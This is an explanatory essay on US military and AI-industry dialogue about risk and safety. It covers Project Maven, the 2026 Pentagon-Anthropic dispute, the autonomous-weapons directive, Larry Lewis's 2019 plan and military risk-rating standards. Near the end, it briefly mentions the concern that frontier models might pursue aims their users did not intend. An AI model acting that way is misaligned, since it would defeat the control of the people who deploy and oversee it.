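# Improving dialogue between the US military and the AI industry on risk and safety: a plan of action and its obstacles

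## How the US military and the AI companies came to depend on each other

In dialogue on risk and safety, the US Department of Defense and the companies that build AI systems share what they know and fear about the military use of those systems, including how and in what settings the systems fail and who decides what they may do. The subject dates from about 2018, when Google gave up a military AI contract after its employees protested. In 2019 Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA published an action plan for better mutual understanding. Officials, companies and researchers have since proposed a shared vocabulary, regular meetings, joint testing and the reporting of failures. In 2026 a second, much larger dispute, between the department and the AI company Anthropic over the permitted uses of its models, strained these efforts.

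### The parties

The department is commonly called the Pentagon, after its headquarters near Washington. Since September 2025, the government has also called it the Department of War under an executive order. A formal change of name would take an act of Congress, as the defence reporter Vincent noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The uniformed services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) train the troops and develop most of the weapons. The combatant commands direct operations using the troops and weapons the services supply.

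Responsibility for AI has shifted within this structure. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which opened in 2018, coordinated the larger AI projects. A December 2021 memo created its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved it one level down, under the under secretary for research and engineering. Supporters said the move put AI research and deployment under one official, but the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls it "an effective demotion". The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and leads its other innovation offices, according to the War Department's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*. He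 has been the department's main public voice on the AI companies.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that autumn the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name marks no technical milestone, and the office's programmes and partnerships continue, but Vincent found that its website now names only two officials. The Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI was also short-staffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing Congress's auditors.

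The companies on the other side develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). They train each model on an enormous amount of text and other data. It can then summarise a report, write software or, as an "agent", carry out a task of many steps by operating other programs. The same model may draft letters in a law office and sort intelligence in a military headquarters. The military often uses these models through other firms. The data-analysis company Palantir builds military software that includes other companies' models, and Amazon and Microsoft supply computing infrastructure.

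### Why the military buys its models

The Pentagon can turn to large defence contractors that work to its orders for fighter jets and bombs. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, in 2018 that AI is different because the leading work is done by technology companies whose main customers are civilians. The Pentagon was shorter of people than of money. Chris Lynch, who then ran its Defense Digital Service, said that the department would go ahead with lesser experts if it had to, but that the product would be less capable and might put troops in danger. Joshua Marcuse, who managed a review of AI ethics for the Pentagon, contrasted American experts, who "have to choose to work with us", with China's, who can be conscripted.

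The other reason the military buys AI models rather than building them is that the technology changes quickly. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If the government spent years building its own model, it would probably finish well behind the market. Even buying models does not entirely close the gap. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. On the government systems, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

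The companies' dependence on the Pentagon is harder to establish, because they have a very large civilian market and one of them showed in 2018 that it could walk away from Pentagon work. Still, they want the contracts, and a former Google employee described to the Center for Public Integrity a split between executives who answer to shareholders and staff who have to build the technology. The industry also depended on government in the past. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said in 2019 that Silicon Valley had grown in large measure out of government technologies, including radar, the internet and GPS.

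### Project Maven

Project Maven was the military's first big effort to use AI in warfare. Drones were recording more surveillance video than analysts could readily get through, so Maven's software marked the types of object in the footage to help analysts narrow their search for potential targets. The algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes, according to people familiar with the partly classified programme. Maven accounted for only about $70 million of the Pentagon's budget of some $600 billion in 2017.

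In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition calling on the company to end its work on Maven. The former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that they had heard "drones," then thought of machine learning and automatic target recognition, and soon after of targeted killing. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It kept working on Maven until the contract ended in early 2019.

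The Pentagon took this badly. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," officials wrote that June in an internal memo to about fifty colleagues. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's share, so the work was not in danger, but the department worried about losing goodwill among the engineers it would need later. It started the new Joint AI Center on humanitarian projects, such as disaster relief, and asked a board of outside technology executives to draft ethical principles, with public hearings along the way.

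Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven before taking over the Joint AI Center, described Maven as a symptom of a longer estrangement when he appeared with Walker at a conference in November 2019. He listed causes including Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, Apple's stand on encryption, the two sides' different speeds and business models, and mistrust. "We started talking past each other instead of with each other," he said (Breaking Defense, *Google To Pentagon*). He granted that the Pentagon did not make it easy for companies that wanted to work with it. On Maven in particular, he blamed a lack of transparency. He said the government had been willing to talk, but Google had at first been reluctant to discuss its part in public, and "wild stories" filled the gap (FedScoop, *Google’s departure from Project Maven*). Walker called the withdrawal a "reset" on one contract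 while Google worked out its principles. By then the company was helping the Joint AI Center with cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, though it still declined to work on weapons.

Shanahan's explanation seems right but incomplete. He insisted that Maven was not a weapons project, and better information might have calmed some of the people who thought it was. Yet its official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and, as Breaking Defense pointed out, analysis of drone video could find targets for other forces to strike. An engineer could understand all of this and still refuse to take part. The former Google employee spoke of colleagues who felt "morally complicit" in things they did not agree with, and more briefings would not have removed that disagreement.

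### From video tagging to frontier models

Maven continued without Google. Palantir built its descendant, the Maven Smart System, which is now the Pentagon's flagship AI platform. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow and direct operations. Its use has surged across the military in 2026. That November, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of the programme.

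The Pentagon began buying frontier models on a large scale in July 2025. It gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little step-by-step instruction (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). It did not specify the missions. More about its dealings with the four companies became public in September 2026, after the news site the Intercept had sued for documents (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

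Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people in the department used it in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The site offered Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). GenAI.mil handles information that is sensitive but not secret, a category the CDAO labels level 5.

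The military keeps secret material on classified networks, which are separate computer systems closed to the public internet. Only people with a clearance, or official permission to see classified information, may use them. The Pentagon grades these networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 holds secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Once an AI company's model runs on such a network, company staff without clearance cannot see the military's prompts or the model's responses.

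AI tools helped the US military plan operations in the 2026 war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The tools drew intelligence together and helped to prioritise targets and build strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack. The 13,000 figure covers all the targets struck, including any for which AI was not used. These uses go well beyond the role the Pentagon described in 2018, when it defended Maven's software by saying that it only labelled objects in video.

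On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its level 6 and level 7 networks. The first announcement listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a young company backed by NVIDIA. Oracle joined within hours. Several of the eight supply chips or computing infrastructure, and not all are known for frontier models of their own. The Pentagon describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". It did not say when the models would arrive or what they would cost, and some companies were still settling details, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

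Anthropic was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). Its absence stood out because Claude was already running on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven software. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this was a mistake regardless of the dispute. He estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, and he expected the rest to follow within the month. The move took months even though it was a priority, which suggests how heavily the military had come to rely on a single supplier. It now relies on several, which reduces any one company's leverage but leaves the military just as dependent on the industry as a whole.

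### The directive on autonomous weapons

Much of the argument between the two sides concerns weapons that can attack without further human input. The Pentagon has had a written policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was in force when the dispute with Anthropic began.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous. A "specific" group means something like one particular formation of tanks, so a weapon programmed to find and attack any tank of a given model would count as autonomous.

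The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. A person does not have to approve each shot, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, but must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, with due care and within the law of war. The weapon may then operate on its own. The "appropriate" level of judgment has never been clearly defined, and the phrase was already confusing Pentagon officials in 2018.

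The firmer requirements concern testing and approval. A weapon must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

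The requirement for senior review exempts semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles in a mass attack on a base or ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. At the end of 2018, six years after the first version of the policy, the Center for Public Integrity reported that no weapon had gone through the review.

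It is unclear how much of the directive applies to frontier models. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of them inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. On a plain reading, a model that helps planners rank targets, as AI tools did in the Iran war, needs no senior review, although its errors could kill people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right and for changing the definition to match.

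The rules are changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that to keep pace with AI. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update carried risks for American troops and allies, and asked what protections there would be if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' judgment over the use of force. Days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the review process into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets.

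The military is preparing to field autonomous systems in far greater numbers. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), an internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and describes its mission as "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass.

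## The 2019 action plan and the argument for dialogue

Larry Lewis published his action plan, *Resolving the Battle over Artificial Intelligence in War*, on 29 November 2019 in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google's work on Project Maven ended the same year. Lewis directed the Center for Autonomy and AI at CNA, a nonprofit that does research for government agencies, and had earlier studied how American forces came to kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake.

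The US National Defense Strategy relied on AI to deter war and to gain an edge in fighting it. In the article's abstract, Lewis names two difficulties: the Pentagon's relationship with industry was changing, and many people feared that military AI would be unsafe. Tension between the Pentagon and industry could put the strategy at risk. He proposed a process for improving "mutual understanding and dialogue", which should give both sides a better shared understanding of the risks and of ways to make military AI safer. Each company would still make its own decisions.

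Only RUSI members can read the full article, and the public abstract does not list the plan's steps. Much of the reasoning is in three open papers that Lewis wrote for CNA in 2018 and 2019. The last reuses a paragraph and a chart from the article.

### What Lewis wanted the two sides to discuss

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, begins with a story about the oil company BP. In 2007 its new chief executive promised to put safety first, and one of his new rules required staff to keep lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. A US commission blamed managers who had not identified the risks they faced. Lewis suspected that the debate on military AI was also focused on the wrong risks. People were arguing about machines that turn on humanity, while he expected deaths to come from more ordinary failures.

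Lewis therefore wanted participants to separate two kinds of AI. Narrow AI performs a specific task in a limited setting. His example was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat human champions at the board game Go but would have had to start from scratch if the board size changed. General AI could take on new and undefined problems as a person does, and might far outperform people. Lewis wrote that only narrow AI existed and that general AI was many decades away, if it was possible at all. He cited one researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years. He thought Elon Musk's warning about an immortal machine dictator belonged in a separate discussion of future threats.

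Lewis also wanted people to argue from evidence. He borrowed the idea of a deliberative debate from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In such a debate, people with different views openly give the reasons for their positions. Lewis thought opinion polls were a poor basis for law because attitudes to new technology change quickly, as they did with the telephone, which people once feared.

Lewis most wanted to discuss operational risks, which arise when troops use a system in the field. One is overtrust. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator had information that it was not a missile but approved the shot, which killed the pilot. Troops can also trust a system too little. Some units in Iraq and Afghanistan kept using familiar equipment when they could have had something better. Another risk is fratricide,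 the killing of one's own side. When Lewis and his colleagues analysed past cases, they found that someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly but the information never reached the shooter, a problem that even a perfect image classifier could leave unsolved.

In *AI Safety*, a report for the US Navy, Lewis (2019) says that the Navy can study operational risks itself, through experiments that test new ways of operating and measure the results. But it needs industry and universities to help with the technical risks, because it lacks the expertise for basic research on them. Lewis lists three groups of technical risks: bias, unpredictable or unexplainable behaviour, and tampering by an enemy.

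Lewis uses bias as an example of what collaboration would involve. Academics studying software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend had distinguished several meanings of "fair". The software could be unfair by rating one group as high risk more often than another, or by being wrong about one group more often. Making it fairer in one sense makes it less fair in others and can make its predictions less accurate. The Navy and its partners would first have to choose a meaning, then measure fairness in that sense, and accept less fairness in other senses and possibly less accuracy. Questions like these need engineers and people with experience of operations. Lewis complained that safety had become "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" at the Pentagon, which was drafting principles and looking for ethicists.

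### Understanding, agreement and trust

The abstract does not define "mutual understanding". A usable definition is that each side can correctly state the other's view of a risk, even if it disagrees. Suppose a company's engineers expect tired analysts to approve whatever targets a model suggests, while officers expect their review procedure to catch the model's errors. The two sides understand each other once the engineers can explain how the review works and why the officers rely on it, and the officers can explain what the engineers think will go wrong.

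Trust is a separate matter, which Lewis defines, using a dictionary, as "assured reliance on the character, ability, strength, or truth of someone or something". He applies the definition to soldiers and their equipment, but it also applies to institutions. A company may know the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in detail and still doubt that the next defence secretary will keep to it. The Patriot operator, by contrast, trusted his system without understanding how it could fail.

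Ignatius's newspaper column *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, written at the time of the Google revolt, gives an example of understanding without agreement. An engineer was told that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent American excesses. He understood the argument but replied that these safeguards meant little to him because he was not a US citizen.

Lewis seems to have meant dialogue to produce understanding rather than agreement, because he expected companies to go on making different choices. Google could therefore have left Maven even after an entirely successful dialogue. If the goal were agreement, dialogue would count as a failure every time a company turned down a contract.

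### The argument in five premises

Lewis does not set out a formal argument in the open papers, but his case for dialogue needs roughly these premises:

1. The US military depends on commercial AI.
2. Part of the friction between the military and the industry comes from mistaken beliefs about risk.
3. Structured exchange corrects such beliefs.
4. Corrected beliefs make systems safer.
5. Each company stays free to choose whether to work with the military.

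The claim that the military depends on commercial AI is the easiest to support. Lewis compared the research budgets of Amazon, Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Google's parent company with the US government's spending on networking and information technology research. The companies spent six times as much in 2010 and 15 times as much in 2018. The comparison is loose because the company figures seem to cover all research, including work on phones and chips, and the government figure is not specific to AI or the military. Still, the direction is hardly in doubt. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, a RAND study (Voss and Ryseff, 2022), also found that the Pentagon no longer drives investment in these technologies.

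The Pentagon needs safety information from AI companies even when it can replace individual suppliers. It found substitutes for Google on Maven and, in 2026, for Anthropic in most of its classified work, so one might object that it has little reason to listen to any one company. The best reply comes from Lewis's comparison with the early nuclear age, when civilians held most of the technical knowledge that safety required. Each frontier model has its own weaknesses, and the company that trained it usually knows them best. Switching suppliers gives the Pentagon bargaining power, but it then has to learn the new model's weaknesses from that model's engineers.

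### Mistaken beliefs and the surveys of AI workers

The argument for dialogue depends mostly on the claim about mistaken beliefs, because better information will not help much if engineers and officers clash over wanting different things. Lewis was confident that misinformation played a part. In *Recommendations for the US Government's 2018 AI R&D Strategy Update*, Lewis (2018) wrote that some common fears were "out of step with the current state of the technology" and that others ignored how the military actually uses its systems. He wanted government, industry, academia and the public to address these fears through dialogue. But he also mentioned a cause of friction other than error, which is that companies worry about losing foreign customers if they work closely with the US government.

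People who work between the two communities have often said that they lack a shared understanding. A small 2016 interview and survey study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Copia Institute attributed the strained relationship to a lack of productive dialogue and mutual understanding. In 2022 the Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* called for policymakers and technical experts to develop a shared understanding of modern AI, and for the Pentagon and its industry partners to align their priorities. A contributor to CNAS (2026) still saw a "lack of shared context" between AI companies and national security officials, in part because the companies do not know about classified threats. These are informed judgements, but none measures how much of the friction comes from misunderstanding.

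Two surveys of technology workers come closer. The first is *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six US metropolitan areas and received 160 replies, a response rate of 4%. (CSET later reported 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4%.) Among those who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

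Respondents' willingness to work on a project varied widely with the type of project. The researchers asked each respondent about one of five hypothetical contracts. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those asked about improving augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in battle. These groups had only about 20 people each, and a headset is not a weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence of what engineers think about AI that picks targets.

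Respondents knew little about the Pentagon's AI work. Of those surveyed, 59% were not at all familiar with any specific project, and 67% were not at all familiar with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which it had adopted only in February 2020, a few weeks before the survey began. People who knew more about the Pentagon tended to feel more positive about working for it. This is consistent with Lewis's argument, but also with the simpler explanation that people who already like the military are more likely to learn about it and work with it.

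Ignorance is also different from a false belief. When respondents gave reasons against military work in their own words, 59% mentioned doing harm. One worried about officials "who don't understand the potential and limits of AI", a belief that someone could check and perhaps correct. Another objected that the department's basic purpose was not to bring humanity together, and facts seem unlikely to change that person's mind. The data fit both conclusions that *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws from the survey: that AI professionals are "largely undeterred" by ethical concerns, and that discomfort over military use and fear of causing harm were the most common reasons for staying away.

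RAND conducted the second survey in 2021 and published it in 2022. It received 1,178 responses, a response rate of 1.1%, from software engineers who had graduated from leading universities or worked at large Silicon Valley companies or defence contractors. RAND asked how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, whereas CSET had asked its own respondents whether they would do the work themselves. According to CSET, which compared the two surveys, most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of uses, including AI that intercepts unmanned weapons or helps after natural disasters. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. RAND concluded that there was no unbridgeable gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley (Edwards, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, 2022).

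So few people replied that either survey could be far from accurate. Both also recorded how respondents felt about military AI but did not test their understanding. Neither, for example, asked engineers to describe the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and then checked the answers. The Pentagon paid for RAND's study, and the research plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, expresses the hope of helping each side understand the other. However, the plan left out officers and proposed to question engineers, other technology workers, computer science students and academics, and the general public.

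The surveys suggest that hostility in the industry was less widespread than the Maven protest implied, and that it was strongest where AI might kill without supervision. They don't show how much of it rested on mistaken beliefs, and both predate the Pentagon's purchase of frontier models. A more recent poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, covers the American public, so it cannot replace a new survey of AI workers. ITIF (2026) found that 79% want a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require this. Some of that 79% may believe the rules are stricter than they are, and correcting that belief could well increase opposition.

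### Whether talk corrects beliefs

There is little direct evidence that structured exchange works. Lewis recalls that technology experts who talked with the Pentagon were surprised to learn how slow and deliberate its testing and legal reviews were. They came from companies that release products quickly and fix them later, and had apparently expected the military to do the same.

In the CSET survey, Aiken and colleagues asked respondents about the Pentagon's ethical principles, then gave them a link to the principles and asked whether these changed their willingness to work on military projects. More than half of the 72 people who answered said no, and almost all the others said they were now more willing. A link to a document is a much weaker intervention than months of discussion, and respondents may have overstated its effect. Still, the information seems to have made a minority more willing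 to do military work.

Because of that result, officials might treat dialogue as a recruiting tool. In Axios's *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019), Lewis praised the Pentagon's first AI strategy for taking a strong stance that there are "virtuous uses of AI" in war, such as reducing civilian casualties. But an engineer who learns exactly how software contributes to an air strike may become more worried. If an exchange could only end with engineers feeling better about the military, it would be public relations. Lewis's emphasis on reasons and evidence favors a more open exchange, provided that the Pentagon accepts that some companies will listen carefully and still decline.

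Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The facts that would settle an argument about a system's performance may be classified, and most of a company's engineers are not cleared to see them. This limits the exchange, but it can still be useful. Lewis discussed the Patriot case and the common causes of fratricide in public reports, and much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of AI models is also public.

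The dialogue should also include integrators, who build a model into a working military system. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) studied the use of AI in decisions to resort to force, and argue that integrators are a neglected group between the developers and the military users, and need a deep understanding of both. Palantir had this role when Claude ran inside its Maven software. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic alone could leave out the people who decide what an operator sees on the screen and how easily the operator can question it. However, three parties will find it harder than two to agree on who is responsible for what.

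### From better beliefs to safer systems

Lewis's evidence for the link between knowledge and safety came from the war in Afghanistan. Analysts working for the American and allied forces reviewed several hundred incidents in which those forces had killed or injured civilians. They found that mistaken identity caused such incidents more often than people had recognised, and that in Afghanistan drones were more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The command changed its tactics in response and corrected a shortcoming in its guidance that had survived four earlier versions. Training centres in the United States taught the lessons to troops before they deployed. Civilian casualties caused by the allied forces fell. Special operations forces also completed more missions successfully, because the same weaknesses in their targeting had been causing both civilian casualties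 and failed missions.

This is good evidence that a military can learn from its mistakes, but weaker evidence for dialogue with industry, because the analysts worked for the military and no technology company was involved. The commander, General Stanley McChrystal, had also decided beforehand that civilian deaths were undermining the mission, so the analysts were telling him how to do something he wanted to do.

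Knowing that a machine is unreliable also does not always stop people from following it. Lewis describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" through a building and watched it go the wrong way, drive in circles or shut down. When the researchers then staged an emergency, every volunteer followed it. A briefing on overtrust would probably not have saved the pilot whose jet the Patriot shot down, because the operator already had evidence against the machine's recommendation. Lewis proposes changing procedures and training instead. In Afghanistan, commanders moved important judgements to an earlier stage of planning, so that troops had fewer to make under fire. He also wants operators to practise with AI systems in realistic exercises until they have seen for themselves where the systems fail.

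His concern with overtrust has gained support since the military adopted language models. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026) argues that the debate over lethal autonomy obscures a deeper danger, and cites research suggesting that tools built on these models can undermine human thinking and communication. Even a model used only to write summaries could have this effect, and rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

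An organisation may also understand a risk and accept it for the sake of speed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the Pentagon's workforce should accept more industrial and operational risk, but warns against "gutting the Pentagon’s testing capacity". Dialogue cannot make up for a lack of testers. A company might clearly explain a weakness in its model to an official who understands it but has nobody free to test for it. Lewis asked the Navy to name a single point of responsibility for AI risk, which would at least make clear who should receive such a warning. Correcting mistaken beliefs makes systems safer when someone has the authority and staff to act on the corrections, but the Pentagon's office for responsible AI has been short of staff.

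### Whether companies are free to choose

In 2019, companies could decide for themselves whether to work with the military. Google left Maven, and the Pentagon complained but did not punish it. The government's treatment of Anthropic may have changed this, according to an opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026). If it sets a precedent, the article argues, companies will conclude that refusing unrestricted access to their systems could bring "punitive government action", and many younger firms will avoid government work.

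The freedom to walk away matters to dialogue as well as to business, because it helps keep the exchange honest. A company that expects punishment for voicing doubts has a reason to keep them to itself, and the Pentagon then loses information it wanted.

The CNAS contributor who wanted more shared context also made a serious case that Anthropic had overreached, arguing that a company with no accountability for protecting the nation should not add restrictions beyond those set by Congress and the courts. Lewis's phrase about choosing a path does not settle this, because it could mean only accepting or declining a contract, or it could include selling a model on the condition that the buyer does not use it for certain things. The difference hardly mattered when Google declined to renew its contract, but it matters a great deal in the current dispute. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS,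 2026) describes a Pentagon that believes it must have the best models without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive warns of mass surveillance and of weapons that choose whom to kill. The public is also divided, with 45% in the ITIF poll opposed to using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35% in favour.

### What has aged since 2019

Lewis wrote when the Pentagon was courting a reluctant industry. By June 2025, Silicon Valley was "swinging hard toward defense work", according to Axios' *Tech's dance with Pentagon speeds up* (2025). The Army had just announced that four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, would become lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The two sides have also partly switched roles on caution. Lewis contrasted the military's careful testing with the industry's rush to release products, but in the 2026 dispute a company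 asked for limits and the Pentagon objected to them.

The assumption that general AI was decades away has held up worst. Lewis described narrow AI as unable to adapt if the problem changes even slightly. Frontier models, which handle a wide range of tasks and are used as agents, fit his description of general AI much better than that of narrow AI. They appeared within seven years of his Navy report.

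Lewis's advice to discuss the two kinds of AI separately is therefore hard to follow today, because the same product now raises concerns both that operators will trust it too much and that it might pursue something its users did not intend. His mistake about timing also bears on his case for dialogue. In 2018 he treated fears about general AI as a misperception that better information would correct, but an official who took his estimate to a meeting with an AI company would have needed correcting. The error would have gone uncorrected if one side had only taught the other, so Lewis's own rule of arguing from evidence is the better guide.

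Lewis's answer on accountability needs the most revision. Some philosophers feared that nobody would be responsible if an autonomous system killed unlawfully. Lewis replied that this problem does not arise with narrow AI, because it is a tool without a will of its own and commanders answer for their tools. He wrote that they are responsible for a malfunction if they could have anticipated it. The chain of command still exists, but it is harder to say what a commander could have anticipated when an agent chooses its own steps. Lewis also explicitly limited his answer to a world without general AI.

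## What each side means by risk and safety

Lewis wanted officers and engineers to understand each other's view of risk. This is difficult because the two professions measure it differently. Military safety engineers start from a particular system in a particular use and work out how it could hurt someone. AI companies start from the model and study what anyone could do with it and whether it might act against its developers' intentions. Both call their subject "safety", so an officer and an engineer can agree that a model is safe but mean different things.

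### How the military rates a risk

The Pentagon's method is system safety, and its rules are in the standard MIL-STD-882. The current revision, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which the Pentagon amended in September 2023. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the latest version. The Department of the Air Force's safety rules of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cite 882E.

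A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. Frayed wiring in an aircraft is a hazard, and a fire it starts is a mishap. Risk combines the mishap's severity with its probability.

The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause such harm. No weapon could meet that definition, so in practice engineers aim for acceptable risk, meaning risk that an authorised official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation".

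Engineers first put each possible mishap into one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
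- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

The top category, "catastrophic", begins at a single death, so it includes both a mishap that kills one person and one that kills a thousand.

Engineers then estimate probability, from "frequent" (likely to happen often in the life of an item) down to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million). They use measured rates if they have them and verbal descriptions if they don't. The two ratings together give the risk level:

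| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic hazard never falls below medium unless engineers eliminate it altogether, and no amount of training or warning counts as eliminating it.

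The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design. The second is to change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe, the third is to add devices that interrupt the mishap, and the fourth is to add alarms. Signs, procedures and training rank last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

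An official must formally accept whatever risk remains before the system exposes anyone to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition policy, the programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive may accept serious ones, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. For serious and high risks, a representative of the command that will use the system must also agree.

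Software gets an additional assessment because its chance of failing is hard to estimate. Engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control to determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. Software that acts on its own gets the most scrutiny, while software that only informs an operator usually gets less.

### How the companies rate a risk

The AI companies describe their method in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, and the details below date from 2025.

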